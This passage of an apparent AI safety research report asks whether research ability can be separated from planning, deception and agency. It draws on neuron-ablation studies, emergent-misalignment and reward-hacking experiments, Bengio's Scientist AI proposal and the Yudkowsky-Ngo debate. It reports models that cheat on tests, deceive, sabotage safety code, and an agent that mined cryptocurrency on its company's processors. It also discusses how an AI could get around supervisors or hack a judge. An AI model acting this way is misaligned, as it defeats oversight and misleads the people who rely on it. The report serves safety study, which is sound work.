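| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

On average, the loss was 25.9 points within an area and 2.5 points across areas, and all six models showed this pattern. Shared vocabulary could have produced some of the pattern, because social problems mention people and physical ones mention objects. But GPT-2, an older model that can handle such words and yet can't solve the reasoning problems, separated only language from everything else, so the finer divisions seem to come with the ability to reason.

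Han and colleagues suggest that specialization protects a model from interference. If the same neurons handled logic and social inference, learning more about one could overwrite what the model knew about the other. Brains might also specialize to save energy, but nothing in these models' training rewarded them for using fewer neurons. Han and colleagues' explanation resembles Cosmides and Tooby's argument that specialized mechanisms work better than general ones, although here training rather than evolution produces them. The specialized neurons are not modules in Fodor's sense, since they are in the same layers and nothing suggests they lack access to information from the rest of the model.

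The separation is least certain for social reasoning, the area most relevant to strategic agency. There, the difference between damage within the area and damage across areas was not statistically significant (p = 0.074 in one direction and 0.146 in the other). With only nine social tasks, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

### How much ability the damage removes

Han and colleagues' main method replaced the neurons' activity with what it would have been on the other problem in the pair, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced formal reasoning by 32.9 points. Setting the same neurons to their average activity reduced it by only 8.0 points, and setting them to zero by 6.2. A model can evidently do fairly well without the neurons most important for reasoning, even though the wrong activity in them can mislead it badly.

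A developer who wanted to remove an ability would therefore have to disable many more neurons, and the damage would become less specific. The researchers tested this in the same model, using their main method:

| Share of neurons disabled | Loss within the same area (points) | Loss in other areas (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

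Increasing the damage from 0.1 to 5 per cent more than doubled the loss within an area but multiplied the loss elsewhere by about eight. With prawns and peanuts, a tiny specific component was enough to stop a person from eating one of them. Reasoning in these models seems to have a specialized core surrounded by many neurons that also help with other tasks.

Permanently removing neurons may not be the best way to change a model. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling particular components produced errors like those of people with aphasia, but the effects depended on the examples the researchers used to find the components. Steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs, carried over better to other tasks.

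### Theory of mind and its neighbors

Other researchers have looked for the parts of language models that support theory of mind, which a liar usually needs. *The LLM Language Network*, a 2025 study led by Badr AlKhamissi, used a method from brain scanning to find units that respond more to language than to other material. It reports that disabling these units harmed language tasks, but that the same approach gave mixed results for reasoning.

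*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a later model that developed one group of units that responded selectively to demanding arithmetic and another that responded selectively to stories about people's beliefs. On a standard scale of selectivity, the arithmetic units scored 0.54 and the belief units only 0.15. Han and colleagues note that the study did not test whether the units were necessary for arithmetic or for reasoning about beliefs.

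*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) tested necessity in 20 language models by disabling the units most active during theory-of-mind problems and, as a control, the least active units. The researchers concluded that theory of mind shares important units with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. For example, someone who says "It's cold in here" may want you to close the window. The control is rather weak, because disabling units that do very little is unlikely to harm anything.

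*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) found that changing a very small set of a model's weights, the strengths of its connections, affected its theory of mind and also made it worse at understanding language. So even a change to very few weights can affect more than the intended ability. If a developer removed a model's theory of mind to make it a worse liar, the model might also become worse at understanding scientific papers or its users' requests.

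Even measuring such side effects can be difficult. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tried to determine whether damage affects a model's comprehension and its writing differently, but withdrew two of its measures. One had no fixed scale, so its values weren't comparable, and the other showed a link between the two abilities only because both scores included the same quantity. A comparison of research with deception could easily run into the same problems, since a point lost on a chemistry test isn't obviously equivalent to a point lost on a test of lying.

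Developers can also build the separation in from the start. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), another project led by AlKhamissi, trained models with separate experts, or groups of parameters, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. According to Han and colleagues, this specialization preserved reasoning performance and made the models easier to interpret and steer. This is some evidence that separating logic from social reasoning need not make a model worse at either. But the experts work together in one model, and a social expert's ability to understand lies is different from a tendency to tell them.

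### Narrow training with broad effects

Disabling neurons mostly tests a model's capacities. Training can also change its propensities, and these changes sometimes spread far beyond the subject of the training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, its answers to questions unrelated to code sometimes included claims that AI should enslave humans, dangerous advice or deliberate falsehoods. On a selected set of questions, the model gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time, and the original model never did.

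The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so learning to write bad code was not enough to cause the change. The change seems to depend on what the examples imply about the character of whoever is writing the code.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside such models in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found a pattern of internal activity that they linked to a "toxic persona". A model's answers became more harmful when they strengthened this pattern and less harmful when they weakened it. Training on a few hundred examples of good behavior undid much of the damage. These results resemble those from the drawing network, in which one overall setting determined what the system drew even though no part was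 responsible for spirals.

An experiment at Anthropic used training closer to the kind that makes a model good at research. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks it could pass that way. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to deceive in other settings and sometimes tried to sabotage code for safety research. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but engaged in much less of the other misconduct.

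These results are evidence that bad traits can be entangled. They are weaker evidence that research skill is entangled with deception, because the cheating model learned to pass tests without doing the work. But training a model to do research could create the same problem if the model can fake its results and the people checking them don't notice. A tendency to deceive might then come from flaws in the training rather than from anything good research requires.

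### Whether anyone has separated research from planning or deception

None of these experiments separates research skill from planning or deception in one model. Han and colleagues' formal and physical tasks cover inference, but not framing a problem, forming hypotheses or designing tests. In the social task closest to deception, the model in effect judges whether Ali, who has seen a candle in the bakery, believes it is there. No task required a model to plan or to mislead anyone. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and each task took only a short answer, whereas research projects last days or months.

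Deception would be the easier of the two to test. Researchers could find the neurons a model relies on to mislead someone for its own advantage, disable more and more of them, and give the model a long research project at each stage. They would also have to check, perhaps with a different prompt or a larger reward, that the model had lost the ability to deceive and not just the tendency.

Planning is harder to remove because a model needs some of it to design experiments. It would be useful to compare how a model plans an experiment with how it plans to get around a supervisor. Both involve ordering steps and anticipating what might go wrong, so they may well use many of the same neurons. If they do, a good researcher and a schemer would differ mainly in their goals, and disabling those neurons would stop both kinds of planning.

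## Scientist AI and the argument that research needs goals

A developer could try to train a model to do research without ever acquiring goals, rather than removing goals from a finished model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a design, called Scientist AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI catastrophe for more than two decades, argued against hopes of this kind in 2021. He thinks anything able to do hard research already pursues goals in the way that matters.

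### A machine that returns probabilities

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what and gives each one a probability based on the data. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true.

A theory's probability depends on how well it fits the data and how short its description is. Each extra bit in that description halves the theory's starting probability. A theory ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts out 1,024 times less likely, and has to make the data 1,024 times more probable to become equally likely.

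The inference machine averages over the theories instead of choosing the best one. Suppose one theory of how a drug works has a 60 per cent probability and implies a 1 per cent risk of serious harm, while another has a 40 per cent probability and implies a 30 per cent risk. The weighted average risk is 12.6 per cent, but a system that used only the more likely theory would report 1 per cent.

The design also separates what is true from what people write. Language models learn to continue human text, including text by people who are lying or mistaken. Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would then infer the best explanation for why they did. For example, the sentence may be true, or its author may have wanted to sell something.

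Much of this is still a plan. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for weighing theories have so far worked only on short theories in particular subjects, with networks much smaller than the leading models. In the short term, they would adapt an existing language model into a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

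### Three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues say that an agent needs three things, each of which comes in degrees:

- Affordances: the actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has almost none.
- Goal-directedness: preferring some outcomes to others. A chess program that prefers winning has it, but a program trained only to label pictures accurately does not.
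- Intelligence: acquiring knowledge and reasoning with it.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" argues that an AI needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act to threaten human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI, the system it proposes, restricts both goals and the ability to act, in case one restriction fails. Its only action is to return a probability, and each question has one correct probability, so it has no choice about what to say. Its training never rewards it for bringing anything about in the world. It also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a goal from one to the next.

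Scientist AI resembles patients with auto-activation deficit, who answer questions well and otherwise do nothing. But those patients still have preferences, which no longer move them to act, whereas Scientist AI is supposed to have none. It is also meant to lack self-started goal pursuit, deception and situational awareness, but it needs the fourth part of strategic agency, planning, because it has to help design experiments.

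### How agency could come back

A user could add agency to Scientist AI by asking what an agent would do to reach a certain goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. The loop then has a goal, a memory and a way to act, although the system inside it has not changed. Bengio and colleagues propose having a second copy of Scientist AI screen the questions and answers, and they accept that laws and treaties are also needed.

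Forecasts can also influence the events they describe. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it predicts that the bank is safe, they may keep their money in and the bank may survive. Either forecast would turn out right, so the system in effect chooses the outcome. Worse, a system trained to be accurate over many years would have a reason to make the world more predictable.

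Bengio and colleagues would therefore train the system on a fixed set of data and ask it what would happen if nobody saw its answer. That removes the incentive but makes some answers less useful. For example, the bank's managers want to know what will happen when their customers do read the forecast.

A hidden process could also exploit questions with impossible premises. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the training objective equally well, and the process could pick whichever one suited it. The system should therefore refuse questions whose premises are impossible or nearly so.

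The lack of memory protects less than it seems to. A question can contain clues about who is asking and why, and K.C. knew a good deal about his situation without remembering any of his past. Bengio and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest writing questions that don't mention the AI, or that stipulate the AI is cut off from the world.

They also consider whether a goal could hide inside a theory. A hidden agenda would make a theory longer, and ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less likely. Plotting would also use computing power that the network needs for accurate predictions. This is a good argument against goals that don't improve the network's predictions, but it is much weaker when a goal does improve them.

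### Where unwanted goals come from

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop the design. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes explicit agency, which engineers add by putting a model in a loop that prompts it to keep acting until a task is done, from implicit agency, which nobody designed. As an example of implicit agency, it describes an AI agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that started using the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

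LawZero traces implicit agency to the two main stages of training. A model first learns to predict human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals and trying to survive. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, then makes it behave more like a single agent with a strategy. LawZero cites a 2024 paper by Margaret Li and colleagues, who found that this second stage makes a model worse at predicting the full range of human text.

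LawZero concludes that a system trained to judge whether statements are true, rather than to imitate writing, has no reason to become goal-seeking. This conclusion follows only if imitation and reward are the only sources of goals. Yudkowsky's argument concerns a third possible source, the difficulty of the research itself. LawZero left the question of whether its design works in practice to a later post.

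### Searching for thoughts that serve an end

In September 2021, Yudkowsky debated the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who thought an AI could understand the world much better than people do while being much less agentic. They started with mathematics, where the case for separating understanding from agency looks strongest.

A mathematician who can't see how to prove a theorem may notice that it would follow from some simpler claim. She then tries to prove that claim, and if it turns out to be false, she looks for another. She chooses each thought because it might help her prove the theorem. Yudkowsky pointed out that human mathematics is full of goals in this sense. In a later exchange with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, he asked whether an AI that does science would contain a small goal-oriented mind that builds ideas to predict things.

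Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from powerful search itself, whatever its purpose. He compares it to training an AI to drive red cars. It is possible in principle to build one that can't drive blue cars, but the first one that training produces will almost certainly be able to drive both, because the skill is the same. Similarly, he argues, an AI that can search for and find the solution to a hard scientific problem has most of what it needs to find a way around its overseers.

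He thought some kinds of research were riskier than others. Proving theorems that a computer can check is the safest kind. Analyzing data from a particle collider that the AI neither built nor ran is riskier, because the AI has to model the real world. Full science is riskier still, because the AI also has to think up experiments and often has to produce results that people can understand and judge.

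Bengio and colleagues accept part of this view. They describe reasoning and planning as the same type of problem, in which a system searches a vast number of options for the best one. They compare the search for good theories to a nearly blind person with an altimeter looking for the world's highest mountains, who uses the mountains already found to guess where others might be. Someone who searches well in this way chooses each step for what it might lead to.

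The argument that plotting wastes computing power is therefore not a full answer to Yudkowsky. Training should discourage a plan to seize control, which would make predictions worse, but it should still encourage a habit of setting subgoals and working towards them, because that habit would lead to better theories. The disagreement is over whether the habit would stay confined to finding theories.

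### Choosing the next experiment

The doctor in the town with the mysterious illness can show what kind of goal research needs. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the cause is the water, a 25 per cent chance that it is food from the market, and a 25 per cent chance that it is an infection passing between people. She starts with 1.5 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

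A good experiment is one she expects to remove much of this uncertainty. In this simplified example, each theory predicts the result of every experiment with certainty.

| Experiment | What she may learn | Uncertainty left, on average | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare households that boil their water with those that don't | Half the time, it's the water. Otherwise, food and infection are equally likely | 0.5 bits | 1.0 bits |
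| Compare people who eat food from the market with those who don't | A quarter of the time, it's the food. Otherwise, water is twice as likely as infection | 0.69 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Count the patients again | Nothing new | 1.5 bits | 0 bits |

The first comparison is the best choice. The doctor can also plan ahead. If she starts with the water, she has a 50% chance of needing a second experiment, so she will need 1.5 experiments on average. If she starts with the food, the average is 1.75.

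An AI that made this calculation would have an objective (information), a model of the world (what each theory predicts) and a plan (water first, then food if necessary). Yudkowsky is right that this is goal-directed search, since it ranks actions by their consequences. But the calculation includes nothing about whether the AI will still exist tomorrow, what anyone believes about it, or whether anyone is testing it, so this is planning without self-interest, deception or situational awareness.

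The calculation can be unsafe even without self-interest. The doctor could secretly expose three groups of healthy people, one to the water, one to the food and one to a patient. This would settle the question and yield 1.5 bits, so an AI that ranked experiments only by information would put it first. Bengio and colleagues would use the guardrail to reject such experiments.

Deception becomes useful if training rewards the AI for the information it actually obtains. The doctor would refuse to expose healthy people, so the AI would score higher by misleading her about what the experiment involved. It could also score higher by tampering with the records.

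The procedure Bengio and colleagues propose avoids rewarding this directly because it scores experiments by simulation. The system draws a possible experiment, then a theory according to its probability, then a result that the theory predicts. It compares the result's probability under the theory with its overall probability. In the comparison of households, every result is certain under the theory that produced it and has a 50 per cent chance overall, so the ratio is two, which corresponds to one bit. One network learns to estimate these scores, and another learns to propose experiments that score well.

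People would then decide whether to run the experiment, and their decision would not affect the score. Bengio and colleagues still worry that a proposed experiment might involve tampering with the source of the information and suggest explicitly excluding such experiments.

The example leaves out the hardest part, thinking of the water, the food and the infection in the first place. PF, the architect, could choose informative questions but could not develop a vague idea. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger here, because nobody can list every possible theory and score each one. The system has to decide which half-formed ideas deserve more thought, and how it learns to do that is much harder to inspect than a table of experiments.

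### Whether science comes easier than taking power

Ngo replied that some kinds of search may improve much faster than others. Evolution did little to make human brains good at science, but it shaped them in social groups that rewarded gaining power. An AI trained on science would have the opposite history. Ngo therefore expected an AI as good at science as Einstein to be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

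Ngo imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days. It might interpret the results brilliantly but lose track of what it was doing after a month, because its training never required a long memory. Yudkowsky replied that abilities often extend beyond the training. He recalled a language model trained on passages of a few hundred tokens (pieces of words) that could then handle about 4,000.

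They also disagreed about what human evolution shows. Yudkowsky noted that evolution selected humans for making hand axes and outwitting rivals, yet the resulting brains could also build nuclear power stations. Ngo thought this was partly because genes pass on very little knowledge. Each generation had to learn about the world again, which favored a very general ability to learn. A neural network keeps what it has learned throughout its training, so it may face less pressure to become general.

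Ngo's main real-world example was GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could do some reasoning but hardly acted as an agent. GPT-3 is weak evidence about today's systems. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to make models better at both reasoning and acting, so it is hard to tell whether improving one required improving the other.

Shah questioned how strongly an AI must pursue goals to be very capable. He imagined AIs that learn by debating each other in front of a judge. An AI trying to win by any means would consider hacking the judge. But people are very capable, and most of them don't pursue their goals that way. Other participants replied that thinking of a clever argument and thinking of a way to hack the judge lie on a continuum, and that no human could achieve the feats Yudkowsky had in mind. Shah thought a 30 to 50 per cent chance of catastrophe was plausible in this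 scenario.

Some of the disagreement comes from the different tasks being considered. Yudkowsky was asking whether an AI could do something powerful enough, such as designing microscopic machines, to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. He agreed that an AI of ordinary human ability, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. His argument is therefore weaker against a Scientist AI that finds new antibiotics than against one that helps design a safe superintelligence, and Bengio and colleagues hope for both.

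An AI restricted to science and mathematics, sometimes called STEM AI, would limit the remaining pillar, intelligence. Ngo suggested that an AI might understand mathematics and perhaps some other sciences better than any human, but little else. If it knew almost nothing about people, it would have difficulty deceiving them. Yudkowsky thought this might be possible but would not happen by default, because someone would have to work out how to stop the AI from learning about other things. Such an AI would also be poorly suited to helping with research on medicine or economics, where the researcher has to anticipate what people will do.

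### A chess critic that becomes a player

Ngo also distinguished between working out a plan and wanting to carry it out. An AI could describe the best way to reach a goal in an imaginary situation without choosing its words to achieve anything.

A chess program that only labels moves as strong or weak shows the difficulty with this distinction. It has no preference about who wins, but if someone adds a line of code that plays the move with the best label, the combination plays to win, and its opponent could not tell it from a program built to win. Yudkowsky argued similarly that Ngo's planner becomes the dangerous kind of system, without any change inside, if it is given the real world as its imaginary situation and its output is connected to something that can act. He conceded only that a planner that considered only imaginary situations might be somewhat safer.

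The objection shows that the capacity is already there and that a careless or malicious person could use it, but not that the labels are dishonest. The chess critic has no reason to call a bad move strong so that somebody will connect it to a board. Scientist AI is mainly a defense against a system that shades its answers to serve a hidden aim, and Bengio and colleagues openly accept that the danger of human misuse remains.

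The two dangers are harder to separate when the answer is a long plan that nobody fully understands. A person who follows it step by step does what the extra line of code would do. Yudkowsky argued that it makes no obvious difference whether an AI sends a DNA sequence straight to a laboratory or a human reads it and types it into an email. Even an honest plan could have terrible side effects that nobody thought to ask about.

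### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis decides

In the same 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but not with one designing microscopic machines, which he called a different order of problem. He also thought an AI might prove a very hard theorem without deep understanding, by memorizing a huge number of patterns and searching for a very long time.

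The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes checking all 175,187 files and then confirming the result with a second, independently written checker. Neither checker found any errors.

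The proof came before any catastrophe, as Yudkowsky had said it might. But Ngo had also expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems well before it was generally dangerous, so the result doesn't favor either of them. It also doesn't refute the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computers to prove the hypothesis. His example was about an agent that would do anything to reach its goal, and it didn't depend on the proof requiring that much computing power.

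Yudkowsky was not reassured. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he said that the methods should work for anything with a definite test, including making AI better at building AI. He compared the proof to a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, well short of weapons grade but made by a process that could go further. This is consistent with his 2021 remark, which was about what would come first, not how long the gap would be. Williams, by contrast, raises the possibility that the skill does not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming.

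The proof is weak evidence about whether research can exist without agency, because Claude is a language model, not a Scientist AI. LawZero expects implicit agency to arise in language models, so Claude's success can't show whether finding the proof required goals.

A person also supplied some of the direction. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with a simpler version of the setting, then steered the work towards one where he could try to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that this took months of repeated work, whereas most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The OpenAI results are better evidence that an AI can do mathematics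 without continual guidance, though we can't tell from them how much goal-directed search went on inside it.

The problem also lacked most of what Yudkowsky thought made science riskier than mathematics. Riemann had already framed it, and it required no experiments. Alpöge released only the code because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof didn't have to persuade anyone, since a proof checker accepts a valid step whether or not a human can follow it. In medicine or AI safety, however, people often have to judge the work themselves, and an AI could gain by misleading them.

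It is also too early to say whether the proof reflects deep understanding or the broad, shallow search that Yudkowsky thought might be enough. Torres cites a number theorist who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which fits either explanation. A better test of Scientist AI would be to train a system only to estimate probabilities, never reward it for reaching an outcome, and see whether it could help prove a theorem this hard.

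## How far evidence from brains carries over to trained networks

Scientist AI is still largely a plan, so part of the argument that it could work rests on people like the professor who answered questions well but started nothing on his own. His relevance to AI depends on how similar brains and trained networks are, and they differ in how they learn and in what researchers can do to them.

### Injured adults and trained models

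A developer who wants to train a researcher without goals depends on the acquisition claim. Most of the patients provide little evidence about that claim because they learned to reason before they fell ill. Only the mathematician who misread faces comes close to being a test of it, and he lacked at most one of the abilities that deception requires.

Injuries are also a crude way to separate abilities. A stroke or a bullet damages whatever tissue it reaches, so two abilities can fail together just because they depend on neighboring tissue. In a language model, researchers can disable any set of neurons, regardless of location. Han and colleagues found different kinds of specialized neurons in the same layers, and if a brain were arranged like that, no stroke could damage only one kind. The shortage of patients who do research well but cannot plan is therefore only weak evidence that a network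 could not be built to do research well without being able to plan.

The order of learning is different too. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that brains evolved to control behavior and make predictions to control it better. Language models first learn to predict text, and developers then connect them to software that turns their words into actions. This gives some support to the acquisition claim, because a model can learn a great deal in the first stage without acting.

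But the people who wrote the text did act. A programmer's record of fixing a bug includes the guesses that failed, so a model that learns from it benefits from experiments somebody else ran. It also learns how people pursue a goal and get around obstacles. However, *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes that a model trained on such records can describe a course of action fluently but predict poorly whether it will work. A scientist needs to make that prediction well before running an experiment, which gives some support to Chai and Railton's view that inquiry and action belong together.

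Developers then reward models for completing long tasks. To find out why a program is slow and fix it, for example, a model has to form and test hypotheses and keep pursuing the goal for hours. If the automatic check is weak, the model can earn the same reward by fooling the check. The same training run can therefore teach research, persistence and cheating, so finding all three in one model is poor evidence that any of them needs the others.

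Networks have one great advantage over brains as evidence because researchers can copy them. Researchers could not retest PF, the architect, with his brain undamaged, and Woolgar and colleagues had to estimate how intelligent their patients had been before their injuries. With a model, researchers can damage one copy, retrain another and compare both with the original. They can also report every copy they tested, which removes the worry, present in patient studies, that only the most striking cases are published.

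In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a model that can do a given task, which usually make up no more than 5 per cent of it. Neurologists could not use this method on a brain. With a model, researchers can check that it fails the task without the circuit, and that the circuit still does the task when they disable everything else.

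Hanna and colleagues gave five models ten tasks. Five tested the form of language, such as matching a verb to its subject, and five tested its use, such as reasoning or recalling facts. The circuits for the two kinds of task overlapped very little, but so did the circuits for different tasks about form, so low overlap alone did not show that form and use are separate. A second measure, using one task's circuit to do another task, did separate them. Circuits for form did better on other tasks about form than on tasks about use. Even with full access to the models, whether the two abilities counted as separate depended on the measure.

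### A prediction based on aphasia

Researchers have already used a dissociation between language and thought in people to predict what AI would lack. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) starts with evidence from people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their ability to speak and understand speech. Some can still play chess, do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations. Brain scans of healthy people also show that the language network responds to sentences but not to sums or logic problems.

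Mahowald and colleagues distinguished formal competence, getting the form of a language right, from functional competence, using language to do things in the world. Functional competence requires reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation, and social understanding. They argued that because the brain uses different machinery for the two, a system trained to predict the next word might master formal competence without functional competence.

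Aphasia shows that thought can survive the loss of language, but this doesn't guarantee the other half of a double dissociation, that language can survive the loss of thought. Semantic dementia provides some evidence for that half. People with it can still speak but lose general knowledge, such as what color pumpkins are.

The early models fitted the prediction well. GPT-3 wrote grammatical English and could add two-digit numbers, but had trouble with three-digit ones. That description is now badly out of date, since later models can solve much harder mathematical problems. Mahowald and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that "we do not argue that functional linguistic competence is out of reach" for such models, though they doubted that learning to predict words would be enough.

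That doubt has held up better. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) describes how developers make reasoning models by taking a model that has learned to predict text and rewarding it for correct answers to reasoning problems. So developers did add training beyond word prediction, although this doesn't prove that they had to.

Mahowald and colleagues also expected that successful models would need separate parts for language and thought. Engineers could build in these parts, or the parts might emerge during training. Han and colleagues' results fit the second possibility, because disabling a model's language neurons barely affected its reasoning. Hanna and colleagues' results are more mixed.

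Evidence from brains correctly suggested that a network could be fluent in language while reasoning poorly, but it was a poor guide to how long that gap would last. The gap narrowed within a few years once developers rewarded reasoning directly. A gap between research reasoning and strategic agency could close in the same way, and developers have strong commercial reasons to reward models that can work alone for days. To keep the two separate, developers would have to choose not to reward that ability.

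### Clinical tests for language models

A more direct way to apply neuropsychology to AI is to give a model the tests that clinicians give patients. In *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools*, Loconte, Orrù and colleagues (2024) gave such tests in Italian to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all of which are now old models. The tests covered several abilities linked to the prefrontal cortex, including verbal reasoning, understanding metaphors, holding back an obvious answer and judging what other people intend.

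GPT-3.5 was well above average on some tests and clearly impaired on others, including planning and understanding other people's intentions. GPT-4 scored in the normal human range on everything except planning. Judging by these scores alone, GPT-4 resembles the kind of patient who would help answer this report's question, one with intact reasoning but impaired planning.

The planning test was a text version of the Tower of London. PF had a perfect score on the original, so the puzzle is a poor guide to open-ended planning even in people. It is a worse guide to planning in a model. Loconte and colleagues mention evidence that the puzzle also requires good visual and spatial skills, and GPT-4 had only text to work from.

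The researchers chose tests that should be easy for anyone with a healthy brain, so a person's low score is a sign of damage. That inference depends on the assumption Davies described, that everyone's mind has the same basic layout. GPT-4 never had a healthy state, so its low scores can't be interpreted the same way. High scores are also hard to interpret because, as Mahowald and colleagues warn, the test questions may have appeared in a model's training text.

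Later models can carry out long pieces of work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol ran the later stages of another model's training from only a loosely specified request. Watching models like this do research is more informative than giving them puzzles made for patients.

### Agents that run experiments and ignore the results

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analyzes more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific areas. Each agent was a language model plus software that let it use tools and see what they returned. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two kinds of software.

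Some tasks had a known procedure, such as running a simulation of molten glass. Others required the agent to find something out, such as which metals were dissolved in an unknown solution. For that task, the agent could add chemicals, heat the sample and look for a change of color, but the sample was small, so it had to avoid wasting tests. The agents did best on the tasks with a known procedure, where the leading ones came close to the maximum score. On the hardest version of the metals task, even the best agent scored below 60 per cent.

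To examine how the agents had reached their answers, the researchers then labeled each step in a sample of runs as, for example, a hypothesis, a test or a change of belief. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that the sample contained 619 runs.

| What happened during the run | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| It obtained evidence and carried on without using it | 68% |
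| It stated a hypothesis and did not test it | 53% |
| It changed its mind because evidence went against it | 26% |
| It brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under study, did the labeling for these figures, though it agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. Agents ignored evidence most often (in 82 per cent of runs) on tasks with a known procedure, which they were best at, so ignoring a result doesn't always do harm. The figures would also be more informative alongside the same measurements for human chemists, since most people who tried Wason's 2-4-6 task never ran a test that could have proved them wrong.

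The comparison between tasks is more informative. A good chemist works differently when following a recipe than when identifying an unknown substance, but the agents reasoned in much the same way whatever the task.

Ríos-García and colleagues also gave some agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run as a hint. One or two steps were enough to improve results on tasks with a known procedure, but when the agent had to identify a substance, only a nearly complete record helped. By contrast, LD, the kitchen aide who could hardly name a sorting rule, needed only a hint to sort cards well.

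The agents in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) looked more like LD. They had to use the timing of signals in a detector to tell particles apart. Only three of 15 found a measure that worked across the conditions tested, and all three had instructions that named candidate measures. None of the five agents with a fully open task succeeded. One agent correctly rejected a false claim that the researchers had planted, then defended its own choice with three claims that its own tables contradicted.

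Science News notes that it is not yet known how agents built on reasoning models would do on the same tasks, but *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) found a similar problem in newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer from a set of biological data and checked whether the agent noticed. The agent said that the data could not settle the question in only 35 per cent of runs, and in 84 per cent of those it gave the original answer anyway. It therefore noticed the gap and avoided giving that answer in only about 6 per cent of all runs.

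When the researchers reversed the evidence, agents followed it in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 per cent. A biologist might reasonably distrust data that contradict everything known about a gene, but most of the agents that kept their answer never mentioned a conflict.

### Two abilities or two kinds of training

These agents can work through a long procedure but often fail to revise their conclusions based on the results. Ríos-García and colleagues contrast their agents with DENDRAL, a program from 1965 that worked out the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments. It generated possible structures and eliminated those that did not fit the measurements. DENDRAL could not ignore evidence, because its rules made it check every candidate, but it had nothing resembling a plan of its own. AlphaFold has no such plan either, though it learned from data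 instead of following rules that people wrote.

Side by side, DENDRAL and the agents seem to form a double dissociation:

| | Lets evidence decide | Carries out long, varied tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DENDRAL | Yes, for one kind of measurement | No |
| Agents in the 2026 study | Often not | Yes, if the procedure is known |

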